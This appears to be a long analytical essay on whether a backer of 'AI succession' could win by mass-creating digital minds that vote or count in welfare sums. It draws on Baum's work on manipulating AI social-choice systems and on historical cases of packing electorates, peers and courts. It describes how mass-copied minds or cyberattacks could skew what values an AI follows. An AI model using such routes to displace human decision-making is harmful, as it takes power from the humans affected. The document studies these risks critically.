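There is little evidence on whether the public would let digital minds vote. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) lists which political rights people might grant to AIs as a question social scientists still need to study. Caviola and Saad asked experts to forecast public opinion after the creation of the first digital mind. The median forecasts were that, ten years later, 60 per cent of citizens would believe digital minds exist, about 50 per cent would favour basic protection from harm, and 30 per cent would favour civil rights beyond that. The median expert also saw a 37.5 per cent chance that digital minds' rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics.

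These forecasts are guesses by about 50 experts, and they varied widely. "Civil rights" could also mean owning property or making contracts, which people might accept more readily than voting. If the forecasts are roughly right, a human electorate would refuse to give digital minds the vote even when half of it wanted to protect them. A backer would then need a court ruling or an existing law to get its minds onto the electoral roll, as the company had in the opening case.

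## Counting preferences when no vote is held

Creating digital minds may help a backer of AI succession even if those minds cannot get the vote. Governments often justify a decision by adding up what people stand to gain and lose from it, and some AI researchers want advanced AI systems to act on the combined values of society. Both methods depend on whose interests or wishes are counted, and the backer can add to that group by creating more minds. This may be easier than adding voters, because a mind that could feel pleasure but not understand a referendum would have a weak claim to vote, but anyone adding up welfare would still have to include it.

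### Manipulating society's values

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines proposals for AI systems that would take their values from society as a whole. The few such systems that existed in 2024 were mainly research tools, but researchers often suggest the approach for superintelligence, partly because designers do not want to impose their own values on everyone else.

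Baum argues that designers have to make three choices before a system can work out society's values. Standing is the choice of who counts as a member of society. Measurement is how the system finds out what each member values, perhaps through surveys or by watching behaviour. Aggregation is how it combines the answers. A market, for example, measures values by what people spend, which gives rich people more weight. Designers cannot consult society's values to make these choices, because the choices determine what those values turn out to be. The electoral office had the same circular problem when it asked who should vote on admitting new voters.

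Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes the combined values to produce a result the actor prefers. The definition covers teaching ethics as well as rigging a survey. People can manipulate a system by changing its design or by changing the population it measures.

| | Changing the design | Working within a fixed design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals, or create supporters |
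| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None, since Baum treats any change here as a change of design |

Baum imagines a country that builds a powerful AI to follow the values of all living humans. A second country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the values of the survivors. Creating supporters would also change whose values the AI follows, but by adding to the population instead of reducing it. Baum writes that if AI systems have standing, someone could mass-produce them to dominate the result, and this might take no more than copying software onto new hardware. He also warns that a single cyberattack could change the values of a whole mass-produced population, so a rival might take over a bloc that a backer had paid for.

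Baum offers three tests for whether a manipulation is bad: whether society's existing procedures forbid it, whether it makes standing, measurement or aggregation worse, and whether it is wrong under some independent ethical theory. He points out that killing rivals can be neutral on the second test. If standing belongs to all living adults, the dead have none, so the system still counts everyone it should. By the same reasoning, creating supporters is neutral, because the system correctly counts everyone who exists. Any objection to the backer must therefore rest on the law or on an ethical theory that does more than add up people's values.

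Under one such theory, the AI would maximise happiness, whatever people value. Baum accepts that this could also be manipulated, because someone could alter how much happiness beings can feel.

### Extrapolated wishes

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. As Baum describes it, an AI would observe people's existing values and work out what they would value if they were as smart as the AI. "Coherent" refers to the further idea that the AI should act where these improved values agree.

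Extrapolation would reduce the effect of some kinds of manipulation, such as propaganda, because the AI would disregard opinions based on false beliefs. If a backer persuaded its digital minds to favour succession by falsely claiming that it would end all disease, the AI would discount their support.

But someone still has to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. They could include only humans alive today, or also animals, or every mind that can suffer. If digital minds are included, and the ones the backer created value succession for its own sake, greater intelligence need not change their view. The backer could also test designs in advance and copy one that still supports succession after reflection.

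Requiring agreement would stop the backer from winning by numbers alone, because humans and the new minds would disagree about succession and the AI would not act on it. But the requirement, like a unanimity rule, would also let a small bloc obstruct almost anything. Counting only humans' preferences would exclude the new minds, but that is a choice about who has standing, and extrapolating preferences cannot show whether it is fair.

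### Succession as a sum

Suppose AI succession would lower the welfare of each of 8 billion humans by 10 units. A backer of succession can create 100 billion digital minds whose lives would each be worth 1 unit with succession and 0 without it. A life worth 0 is neither good nor bad for the mind living it.

| Outcome | Humans | New minds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new minds, no succession | 0 | None | 0 |
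| Succession without new minds | −80 billion | None | −80 billion |
| New minds, no succession | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New minds and succession | −80 billion | +100 billion | +20 billion |

Creating the minds turns succession from a loss of 80 billion units into a gain of 20 billion, although their creation alone adds nothing to the total and the humans are no better off than before.

The backer needs more than 80 billion minds for the total change in welfare to be positive. If everyone had one vote and all the humans opposed succession, just over 8 billion would be enough. Adding up welfare protects the humans better here because each of them has ten times as much at stake as a new mind. But the backer can also build minds that gain more from succession. If each gained 100 units, just over 800 million would be enough. Larger gains wouldn't reduce the number needed to win an election, because each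 mind would still have only one vote.

### Before the minds exist

On the total view (total utilitarianism), creating the minds and then having succession is better than doing neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that, on this view, enough extra lives can make up for any loss in the quality of lives. If the humans start with 50 units each, or 400 billion in total, this view would favour replacing all of them with just over 400 billion minds at 1 unit each.

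The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019) quotes his version, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are "barely worth living". Many philosophers think this counts heavily against the total view, though the alternatives also have awkward results.

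The average view avoids that conclusion by ranking outcomes by average welfare. The humans' average is 50. If the new minds were created and succession went ahead, the average would be about 3.9, so creating them is worse on this view.

Person-affecting views start from the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On a strict version, nobody has a reason to create the 100 billion minds for their own sake, while the 8 billion humans have 80 billion units to lose. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, replies that they conflate the claim that creating happy people is neutral with the claim that an action can be good only if it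 makes some particular person better off. The climate example counts against the second claim, and someone could reject that claim and still think that creating happy minds is neutral.

Many people who accept the slogan make an exception for miserable lives. *against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one version of it. If a person never exists, nobody can object on their behalf that they would have been happy, but if a person would be miserable, that is a reason not to create them. So if a backer plans minds that would suffer without succession, their prospective suffering is a reason not to create them. It becomes a reason to give them what they want only once they exist.

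Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, which he defends in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), holds that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. A frustrated preference is bad, so the aim is to have as little frustration as possible. Fehige writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

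We can apply this to the example by treating the units as strengths of preference. Under succession, the humans have 80 billion units of frustrated preference. The new minds' satisfaction does not offset this, because the backer gets no credit for creating a desire and then fulfilling it. If no new minds are created and succession does not happen, no preferences are frustrated, so that outcome is best.

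Antifrustrationism has an implication that is hard to accept. If a person's life would be wonderful except for one small disappointment, the theory implies that it would have been better, other things equal, if that person had never existed. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight works that criticise the theory, including one by Arrhenius.

### After the minds exist

If the backer creates the minds anyway, the choice is then between succession and no succession for a population of 108 billion.

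| View | Before the minds exist | Once they exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | Create them and have succession | Succession |
| Average | Do not create them | Succession |
| Person-affecting, adding up the interests of everyone who now exists | Do not create them if succession would follow | Succession |
| Antifrustrationism | Do not create them | Succession |

The average view switches to favoring succession because the new minds have already lowered the average to about 3.7, and succession would raise it to 3.9. The person-affecting view switches too, because the minds now exist and the decision can make them better or worse off. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the complications from person-affecting principles disappear once such beings exist.

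The switch is most surprising for antifrustrationism, because it is the theory least friendly to the backer's plan. Refusing succession would now frustrate 100 billion units of preference, while going ahead would frustrate 80 billion. The theory therefore implies that the plan should be completed, unless the frustration can be removed some other way. In principle, it would work just as well to edit the digital minds so that they stopped caring about succession, though they would probably object, or to edit the smaller number of humans so that they stopped minding it.

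A backer could therefore lose the argument about whether to create the minds, create them anyway, and then win the argument about succession. Both conclusions are consistent with each theory, because the two choices involve different options. But a person who holds one of these theories and wants to avoid succession has to act before the backer creates the minds. Shulman and Bostrom cite a similar argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar that humans have reason not to create beings with much stronger claims than their own, because those beings would be entitled to scarce resources.

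But existing need not give the new minds an unlimited claim. In *Modal Ethics* (2018), the philosopher Melinda Roberts argues that whoever creates people should not leave them worse off than they could have been, unless helping them would mean too great a loss for those who were there first. She does not claim that creating them would make the world better. In the example, each human loses 10 units for each new mind to gain 1, and many people would consider that loss too great.

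Another way to resist the switch is to compare the objections that individuals could make instead of adding up benefits across people, as contractualists influenced by T. M. Scanlon do. A human can object to losing 10 units and a new mind to missing out on 1, so the human's objection is stronger, however many new minds there are. This makes mass production useless, but the backer could instead build a single mind that would lose 11 units if succession failed, giving it a stronger objection than any human. Many people also reject the approach because it seems to ignore numbers even when they should matter, as when a rescuer can save either one person or five.

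Someone who holds the total view could also support a general rule against counting minds created to influence a decision. In this case the rule would give up 20 billion units of welfare, and that loss would fall on minds that already exist. But without the rule, opponents could create just over 20 billion minds that would each lose 1 unit under succession, which would make the total negative again, and the backer could respond by creating more minds. The rule might produce more welfare in the long run by removing the incentive for such a race.

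### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gained so much from any sacrifice that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom use a more neutral term, "super-beneficiary", for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. They distinguish this from a "super-patient", whose higher moral status would make its interests matter more than a human's equal interests.

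Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think that digital minds could feel stronger pleasures than people can. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating affects its reproduction as much. Evolution may therefore have made animals' pains more intense than their pleasures, but an engineer could build minds whose pleasures were as strong as the worst human agonies.

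The Arb Research post doubts that the greatest possible intensity of pleasure differs between minds, partly because it is hard to say what would make one individual's pleasure stronger than another's. It also suggests that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. It notes that Shulman and Bostrom treat fast reproduction as a path to becoming super-beneficiaries, although large numbers do not make any individual more efficient. The 100 billion minds in the example need not be super-beneficiaries, since they outweigh the humans only because there are so many of them.

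If well-being means getting what one wants, a designer can produce it with even fewer resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest minds that want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want someone to press a particular red button at least once. Some philosophers would not count such wishes toward well-being, nor an obsessive desire to number the blades of grass on a lawn. But designers could probably meet stricter standards by giving minds a wish for friendship or knowledge and satisfying it in virtual reality.

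The backer's case is weaker if it could have created minds whose preferences were easier to satisfy. Suppose it had built 100 billion minds that each gained 1 unit from the press of a button. The total would be 100 billion units higher with almost no loss to humans, compared with 20 billion for minds that need succession. So even on the total view, the backer chose the wrong design. Once the minds exist and want succession, though, the better design may no longer be available, and the choice is again between a gain of 20 billion units and no gain.

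Comparing the strength of preferences is difficult, because a person's choices reveal only how much they want one thing relative to another. One response is to give each individual the same total weight to spread over everything they care about. This prevents a backer from gaining an advantage by building minds with superhumanly strong desires, but it favours minds with only one desire. If succession accounts for a fifth of what each human cares about, and for everything that each new mind cares about, one mind offsets five humans. Just over 1.6 billion minds would then outweigh all 8 billion humans. Shulman and Bostrom object that equal weighting could give something as simple as a digital thermostat as much say as a complex mind.

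### Sharing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which leaves humans 0.01 per cent of resources, is meant for the time before super-beneficiaries exist. Each side gives up a little to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend it as a hedge for anyone unsure which moral theory is right.

The Arb Research post objects that they do not explain why humans might find this share 90 per cent as good as having everything. They presumably assume that extra resources matter less and less to people who already have plenty, but the figure depends on how quickly the benefit shrinks. Suppose human welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Cutting resources to a ten-thousandth then removes four of those steps. For that loss to be only a tenth of total welfare, having everything would have to mean having 10⁴⁰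 times the resources at which life is barely worth living. If welfare levels off once people have enough, the 90 per cent figure could hold with far fewer resources. The post also points out that Bostrom had earlier suggested that future humans might find very expensive ways to live much better, which would make 0.01 per cent less valuable compared with having everything.

Sharing becomes harder once the minds exist and can multiply. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if digital minds had an equal claim to a basic income, the payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Paying according to benefit would not protect humans either, because the money that keeps one human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. In its post, Arb Research answers that states already pay disability benefits without wronging people who are not disabled, so they could pay humans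 more because humans need more. That would protect humans as long as digital minds were cheap to run, but a backer could build expensive ones.

In the worked example, if welfare could be transferred as easily as money, the new minds could compensate each human with 10 units and still have 0.2 units each, so nobody would lose from succession. But the total is 20 billion with or without this compensation, so a decision based on the total alone would not require it.

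Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a good division than to keep to one. On the total view, giving the minds everything would still be about 0.01 per cent better than the compromise, so a strict believer would have a reason to take the humans' share as soon as it was safe. Humans would be safer if the minds in charge had some doubts about the total view.

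## Gerrymandering, demographic engineering and the creation of voters

Long before anyone could think of building voters, politicians tried to win by changing the electorate instead of persuading it. Gerrymandering regroups existing voters by redrawing district boundaries. Demographic engineering changes who lives in a place by driving people out, moving people in or influencing births. Voter creation gives existing people a legal qualification to vote that they lacked.

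### Redrawing the map

Suppose the million voters in the opening case elect a parliament of five members, which will then decide on AI succession. There are still 400,000 supporters and 600,000 opponents. If both groups are spread evenly, each district of 200,000 voters has 80,000 supporters, and all five seats go to opponents. A mapmaker who favours succession could draw these districts instead:

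| District | For succession | Against | Seat goes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 110,000 | 90,000 | Supporter |
| 2 | 110,000 | 90,000 | Supporter |
| 3 | 110,000 | 90,000 | Supporter |
| 4 | 35,000 | 165,000 | Opponent |
| 5 | 35,000 | 165,000 | Opponent |

Supporters now hold three of the five seats with 40 per cent of the vote. Opponents have a legitimate complaint, because the map wastes so many of their votes in districts 4 and 5. But the electoral roll has the same million names as before, and a fairer map would undo the damage at the next election. Gerrymandering also fails in a referendum that counts votes nationally, like the one in the opening case.

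Gerrymandering, too, requires a minimum level of human support. With five districts, the mapmaker needs 100,001 supporters in each of three, or just over 30 per cent of all voters. With a very large number of districts, the minimum falls towards 25 per cent. A company that can build voters could start with no human supporters. So gerrymandering is the weakest of the analogies, though it shares one feature with the harder cases. Baum points out that someone can choose among several ethically defensible designs for an indefensible reason. A mapmaker can do this with district boundaries, much as a firm could with designs for a digital accountant.

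### Driving opponents away

Politicians can also stay in power by making opposing voters want to leave, a tactic Glaeser and Shleifer (2005) describe in *The Curley Effect*. They name it after James Michael Curley, four times mayor of Boston in the first half of the twentieth century, whose support came from the city's poor Irish.

Suppose a city has 50,000 Irish and 50,000 English voters, and the mayor gets 80 per cent of the Irish vote and 20 per cent of the English vote, which is half of the total. If 20,000 of the English voters move to the suburbs and nobody changes their mind, he loses 4,000 votes, but his share rises to a safe 57.5 per cent (46,000 of 80,000).

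In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the mayor taxes the other group and passes the money to his own, losing some of it to waste. The "tax" can also be neglect, such as unrepaired streets. It costs him votes among the people he taxes and wins him votes among those he pays, but it also changes who stays. Let R be the number of voters in the other group for each voter in his own, and d the amount by which R falls for each unit of tax. Let v be the strength of group loyalty, b how strongly votes respond to money, k the share of the tax that he wastes, and g the chance that his next opponent comes from the other group. In a simple version of the model, a small tax raises his expected share of the vote if

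d × v/(R(1 + R)) > k × b/(2g)

The left side is what he gains from departures, and the right side is what he loses through waste. If he wastes nothing, the right side is zero and any departures help him.

The policy benefits the mayor because residents can leave, although economists often argue that this freedom restrains bad local government. Contrary to the standard view, a leader who thinks ahead is also more dangerous than a short-sighted one, because migration takes years to change an electorate. The mayor's own supporters may end up poorer even if none of the tax is wasted, because the two groups' work is complementary, so wages can fall for those who stay.

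Boston fits the model in several ways. Curley built playgrounds and bathhouses in Irish districts while the cobblestones of wealthy Beacon Hill fell apart, and he gave public jobs overwhelmingly to his supporters. When a British officer asked permission to recruit Bostonians for the First World War, Curley told him to take every one of them. Between 1910 and 1950 the city's population grew by 19.5 per cent, compared with 63.9 per cent for the whole country, and by 1950 the old Protestant elite had gone.

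This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't test the theory. Streetcars and then cars would have drawn richer people to the suburbs under any mayor. Curley also lost at least five mayoral elections, including those of 1949 and 1951, when the electorate should have suited him best.

Coleman Young, Detroit's first black mayor, won by four percentage points in 1973 and by 12 to 32 points in later elections. Between 1970 and 1990, the black share of the population rose from 43.7 to 75.7 per cent while the total fell from 1.51 to 1.03 million, so the city gained about 120,000 black residents and lost about 600,000 others. Glaeser and Shleifer admit they cannot be sure that Young meant to drive white residents out. He always said he supported integration, the car industry was declining, and many white residents were hostile to him because of his race.

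Zimbabwe, their third case, shows intent most clearly. After Robert Mugabe lost a constitutional referendum in 2000, invaders organised partly by officials of his party seized 1,500 white-owned farms, and he offered to show white Zimbabweans the way out of the country. But white voters were too few to decide a national election. They mattered more because they backed the opposition and employed farm workers who could vote, so this was intimidation as much as a change in the electorate.

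The people wronged in these cases were those who felt forced to leave and, often, those who stayed behind in a poorer city. Nobody received a vote they should not have had. A government that opposed AI succession could use the same method against digital minds already registered to vote, for example by taxing computing until they moved to servers abroad. Because they could leave in minutes, the tactic would be more tempting in this model.

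### Votes made from land and honours

Voter creation is closer to what the company did, because it adds names to the roll. From 1430, a man could vote in English county elections if he owned freehold land worth forty shillings (£2) a year. Someone with land worth £20 a year could divide it among ten friends and turn one vote into ten.

Parliament tried to stop this with the *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695*, which received royal assent in April 1696 despite the date in its title. The Act voided any transfer of land whose purpose was "to multiply Voices" or to split an interest in a property so that several people could vote. It also allowed only one vote for each house, and it stopped trustees and lenders from voting based on land unless they actually possessed it or received the rents. The ban on splitting land depends on why someone made a transfer, which is hard to prove, whereas an official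 can check the rules about houses and rents without knowing anyone's motives.

In many towns the voters were freemen, who usually inherited the status or earned it through an apprenticeship. A town's governing corporation could also grant it as an honour, and at Durham this led to a scandal that changed the law. Victoria County History's *The city of Durham* (1928) reports that the corporation had tightened its rules on new freemen in 1728, mainly to protect local trades. In 1761 one of the city's two members of parliament died soon after a general election. Before the by-election, the corporation repealed the 1728 rule and enrolled 215 new freemen. The poll ran from 7 to 12 December, according to Wellcome Collection's *The poll at the election of a member to serve in Parliament*, and the new voters won it for Ralph Gowland, a local man who had lost earlier that year. His majority was 23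 votes, but his opponent, Major-General John Lambton, took the seat after a petition to parliament.

Parliament responded in 1763 with a general law, *An act to prevent occasional freemen from voting at elections of members*, often called the Durham Act. From 1 May of that year, a freeman could vote only if he had held the status for twelve months before the first day of the election. Anyone who broke the rule lost his vote and owed £100 to whoever sued him. An official who backdated an admission owed £500. A candidate could inspect the records for a shilling. The Act did not apply to London or Norwich.

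The preamble identifies the victims as the existing freemen, whose rights the new admissions infringed, and it also mentions the freedom of elections. This is a complaint about dilution. Parliament accepted it, but let the new freemen keep the honour and only made them wait to vote.

Men who became freemen by birth, marriage or apprenticeship did not have to wait to vote. This exemption was safe in 1763 because no corporation could create 215 adult sons of freemen in time for a by-election. If the law treated a copy of a digital citizen as that citizen's child, the same exemption would allow the company's whole bloc to vote without waiting.

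The twelve-month wait did not stop people who planned ahead. Boydell & Brewer's *How Bedfordshire Voted, 1735-1784* describes how the corporation of Bedford set out in 1769 to escape the Duke of Bedford's influence by creating many freemen from outside the town. The next general election was not until 1774, so the wait made no difference. Surf Wiki, a less reliable source, puts the number of new freemen at 500, in a town of 540 householders, and reports that the House of Commons later upheld the right of all the freemen to vote, however they had been created. A later duke used the same method to regain influence. *June 1790*, from ECPPEC, a research project on eighteenth-century elections, reports that he oversaw the creation of 220 freemen in 1789, in time for the 1790 general election, and that another 129 followed in 1791.

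### Scotland's faggot voters

The 1696 Act did not cover Scotland, where landowners created voters on a large scale after the Reform Act of 1832. People called the new voters "faggot voters", from a word for a bundle of sticks that also meant men who padded out a military muster roll. *'a distant and whiggish country'*, a history of the Scottish Conservatives from 1832 to 1847, explains the usual method. A landowner divided an estate into portions worth £10 a year and leased each one to a supporter for 57 years. Many of them lived in Edinburgh or Glasgow, and some never saw their land.

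The effect could be large because county electorates were small. The Duke of Buccleuch bought one estate that qualified 56 voters in Selkirkshire, where there were only 423 electors in 1835. The Liberals did the same when they could afford to. In 1838 The Spectator described at least 160 Whig votes in Midlothian that rested on paper transfers of land, while the income still went to the original owners. It complained that lawyers had declared the arrangement perfectly legal.

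The victims were again the existing voters. In a Commons debate of 1869, recorded in Hansard's *Motion for a return*, a member recalled an 1837 speech that described the Scots in some of these constituencies as "too honest to be bribed, and too independent to be bullied", but few enough for fictitious votes to swamp them. The transfers were legal, so many faggot voters kept their votes for years, apparently with clear consciences. In 1880 The Spectator found respectable landowners, farmers, a clergyman and a member of parliament on a published list of them. It warned that a Scottish county election might become a contest between two or three wealthy people. The same thing happens in the 10-million-voter country when both sides make copies.

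Vote-making in Scotland had limits that copying digital minds would not have. It was expensive. Conservative peers spent £7,600 on 80 votes in Jedburgh, or £95 each, and by 1840 even Buccleuch, who was extremely rich, complained that he could not go on. The ordinary electorate also kept growing, and in 1865 one of his solicitors wrote that he did not think vote-making in any county could still keep up.

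Buccleuch could also pay to create voters who shared his opinions, but he could not control what they thought afterwards. In the 1840s the Conservatives split over free trade, which Buccleuch came to support. The men who held votes through his inn at Selkirk were "all red hot Protectionists", and people expected them to vote against his wishes at the first opportunity. There is no sign that the party lost the county because of this, and the two factions made a truce there in 1847.

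### Settlers and their children

Demographic engineering can also add people who would otherwise have lived elsewhere or never been born. Baum mentions Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilisation many countries have used to keep particular groups small.

Governments rarely write down that they want to change which group is in the majority, but France did so for New Caledonia, its Pacific territory. In July 1972 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote to the minister for overseas territories, warning of nationalism among the indigenous Kanak. He recommended mass immigration of French citizens from the mainland and from overseas departments such as Réunion. In the long run, he wrote, France would avoid nationalist demands only if people from outside the Pacific became the majority, which required the systematic immigration of women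 and children.

The Kanak share of the population fell from about 46 per cent in the 1969 census to about 42 per cent in 1976. A nickel boom had already attracted many newcomers, so it is hard to say how much the policy contributed. Europeans never became a majority. The Kanak had the same complaint against France that the humans have against the company. France later agreed to keep many recent arrivals off the electoral roll for votes on independence.

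International law forbids some programmes of this kind. Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 bars an occupying power from transferring parts of its own civilian population into the territory it occupies. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court makes such a transfer, direct or indirect, a war crime. The International Court of Justice found in advisory opinions in 2004 and 2024 that Israeli settlements in occupied Palestinian territory breach the rule, which Israel disputes. Establishing a breach does not require proof that the occupier wanted to win a vote. The ban did not protect the Kanak, because France had annexed New Caledonia in 1853 and was not an occupying power there.

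The ban applies to the state that moves people and leaves open what should happen to those who have already moved. Their children have the strongest claim to stay, since they had no say in the move and may have no other home. *Demopoulos v. Turkey* (2010) concerned houses in northern Cyprus that Greek Cypriots had lost in 1974. The European Court of Human Rights declined to impose an unconditional duty to evict large numbers of men, women and children, even to restore the displaced owners' rights. The ruling protects the residents' homes but does not give them a right to vote.

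When Latvia became independent in 1991, it had to decide whether people who had moved there under Soviet rule could vote. The Soviet Union had annexed Latvia in 1940, and by 1989 ethnic Latvians had fallen from about three quarters of the population to 52 per cent. Historians disagree about how far Moscow intended this and how far it just wanted workers for new factories. Latvia recognised pre-annexation citizens and their descendants as citizens, whatever their ethnicity. Most people who had arrived under Soviet rule became "non-citizens", who could live in the country but not vote, as did their children, including those who had been born in Latvia and had never lived anywhere else.

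Soviet-era settlers in Latvia could apply for citizenship, which generally meant passing tests in the Latvian language and history. After a referendum in 1998, parents could register children born since independence as citizens without a test, and since 2020 such children have become citizens automatically in most cases. So Latvia protected its existing citizens by making the settlers and their older children wait or qualify, but it did not let the exclusion pass down indefinitely. The older children have a fair complaint, because they were no more responsible for Soviet policy than children born a few years later.

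### People who were already there

Most of the voters in these cases existed before anyone wanted their votes. A man who lost his honorary vote at Durham kept his home and his work and was no worse off than a few months earlier. The company's 250,000 minds have no earlier position to return to, and if they lose their votes, they may also lose the only reason anyone had for keeping them running.

Settlers' children are more like the new minds than their parents are, because many of them would not have been born without the programme that brought their parents. But the state could not decide what these children would think, while the company had much more control over the views of its minds. The children went to school, met people from the other community and had about eighteen years to form opinions before they could vote. Messmer could expect new arrivals from France to oppose independence,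 but he had much less reason to be confident about their grandchildren.

Latvia's existing citizens could tolerate the compromise of admitting the next generation partly because that generation arrived slowly and grew up among them. If a country barred the company's 250,000 minds but gave the vote to any minds they produced, the company would need only one more round of copying to create eligible voters.

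## Adding peers, justices and states to force an outcome

A backer needs fewer new members when the deciding body is small. The Durham corporation enrolled 215 freemen to win a single seat in parliament, but in the winter of 1711–12 twelve new members were enough to change how the House of Lords voted. Politicians have since packed, or threatened to pack, the Lords, several supreme courts and the US Senate.

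### Peers

In December 1711 the ministry of Robert Harley, Earl of Oxford, was trying to take Britain out of the War of the Spanish Succession, but the Lords voted 62 to 54 against any peace that left Spain to the French royal family. The Crown could create any number of peers, and Queen Anne reluctantly gave Oxford twelve. Eagles (2018) points out that only ten were new creations, as the other two were heirs whom she called to the Lords early in their fathers' baronies. The twelve took their seats on 2 January 1712, and British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 19* records that the House voted the same day for the adjournment the queen wanted. The Earl of Wharton, an opponent, compared the twelve to a jury and asked whether they would speak singly or through a foreman.

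Britain signed the peace in 1713. After the queen died, the Commons impeached Oxford, partly for advising her to create the new peers. He spent two years in the Tower of London before the Lords acquitted him.

In 1719 a later ministry tried to prevent a repeat. According to Jones's *Peerage Bill*, the king could have created only six more peerages, plus replacements for titles that died out, and 25 hereditary Scottish peers would have replaced the 16 elected ones. The bill would therefore have added up to 15 seats, three more than the 12 Oxford had filled. British History Online's *First Parliament of George I* reports that the essayist Richard Steele, then a member of parliament, said in the debate that ministers were in effect asking to make a large batch of peers just once, after which they would need no more. Robert Walpole complained that one of the bill's promoters had recently become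 a peer himself and now wanted to "shut up the Door after him". The Commons defeated the bill by 269 votes to 177. A cap on new members favours whoever controls the body when the cap takes effect, and so would a cap on new digital minds.

In 1832 a threat was enough. The government of Earl Grey wanted to abolish "rotten boroughs", seats in the Commons with so few voters that a patron could control them. The Peel Web's *The Reform Act Crisis* lists the votes in the Lords:

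| Date | Question | For the government | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 October 1831 | Second reading of the first bill to reach the Lords | 158 | 199 |
| 14 April 1832 | Second reading of a new bill | 184 | 175 |
| 7 May 1832 | Whether to postpone the clauses abolishing seats | 116 | 151 |
| 4 June 1832 | Third reading | 106 | 22 |

Thirty-six more supporters would have reversed the vote of 7 May. Grey asked William IV for 50 to 60 new peers, the king refused, and Grey resigned. But the Duke of Wellington could not form a government, and on 18 May the king gave Grey full authority to create peers. Grey did not have to use it because most opponents stopped voting, though few had changed their minds. A letter of May 1832, later printed in The Spectator (1911), reports that a majority of more than 65 peers opposed at least twenty of the bill's clauses but did not dare to vote. According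 to Hansard, Wellington told the Lords that a threat that kept peers away was "just as bad as its execution".

The Parliament Bill of 1911 replaced the Lords' veto over most laws with a power to delay them. In November 1910 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, had secured George V's conditional agreement to create peers, but he kept the details secret until the following August. Viscount Morley then told the Lords that the king would create enough peers to outvote any opposition to the bill. The Lords gave way on 10 August by 131 votes to 114 (Hansard, 1911). More than 300 Unionists (Conservatives and their allies) had been prepared to abstain, and 37 voted with the government to make sure it won.

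Estimates of how many new peers this would have taken vary widely. The Journal of Liberal History's *The House of Lords pass the Parliament Bill* mentions more than 200, while most speakers in the debate who gave a number put it between 300 and 600. The Spectator explained that creating only a few might have backfired, because peers who were abstaining to prevent a creation would then have been free to vote against the bill, so the government would probably have needed at least 400. A backer who copies digital minds faces the same kind of backlash but can respond with one or two more rounds of copying, whereas George V would have had to find hundreds of suitable gentlemen. Hardie's *The King and the Constitutional Crisis of 1911* quotes the King's diary for that night, in which he was relieved to be "spared any further humiliation by a creation of peers".

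### Justices

The US Constitution does not fix the size of the Supreme Court, so Congress can change it by ordinary law. It did so three times in the 1860s.

| Year | Seats | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1863 | From 9 to 10 | Abraham Lincoln appointed Stephen Field to the new seat |
| 1866 | From 10 to 7, as justices died or retired | Andrew Johnson appointed nobody |
| 1869 | To 9, when 8 justices were sitting | Ulysses Grant filled the new seat and a vacancy |

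Congress was in open conflict with Johnson in 1866, but he signed that year's law himself, and historians disagree about how far it was aimed at him. The 1869 law had a clearer effect on a ruling. In February 1870 the Court held, by four votes to three, that Congress could not make people accept paper money for debts older than the law that created the money. Grant nominated two justices that same day, and in 1871 they helped reverse the decision by five votes to four. Congress had passed the 1869 law before the first ruling, so it probably didn't plan the reversal. Two of Lincoln's own appointees, Field and Chief Justice Salmon Chase, were in the majority in the first case. Chase had issued the paper money as Lincoln's Treasury secretary.

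In February 1937, after the Supreme Court had struck down several of his New Deal laws, Franklin Roosevelt proposed adding up to six justices, one for each sitting justice who stayed on more than six months past the age of 70. This could have raised the number from 9 to 15 at once. He said at first that elderly judges were falling behind with their work, but the plan was openly meant to change the Court's decisions. He had just carried 46 of the 48 states, and his party held more than three quarters of the Senate. But many Democrats disliked giving a president that power, and in July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, where it died.

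In March the Court upheld a minimum-wage law by five to four, after rejecting a similar one the year before. The justice who changed sides had voted in private in December, before Roosevelt announced his plan to add justices, so the timing is evidence against the common view that the threat changed his vote. The plan may have influenced later cases. Roosevelt got his majority anyway through deaths and retirements, and by the middle of 1941 he had appointed seven of the nine justices.

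Venezuela's government packed its supreme court, as Roosevelt had tried to do. In 2002 the court declined to put four officers on trial over that April's coup against President Hugo Chávez, although a legislature friendly to him had chosen the justices. In May 2004 his narrow majority in the National Assembly passed a law that enlarged the court from 20 to 32 justices and let a simple majority appoint justices or annul their appointments. The Assembly used the law to remove the author of the 2002 ruling, and in December it filled the 12 new seats and five vacancies. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2008 that the court had largely stopped acting as a check on the government.

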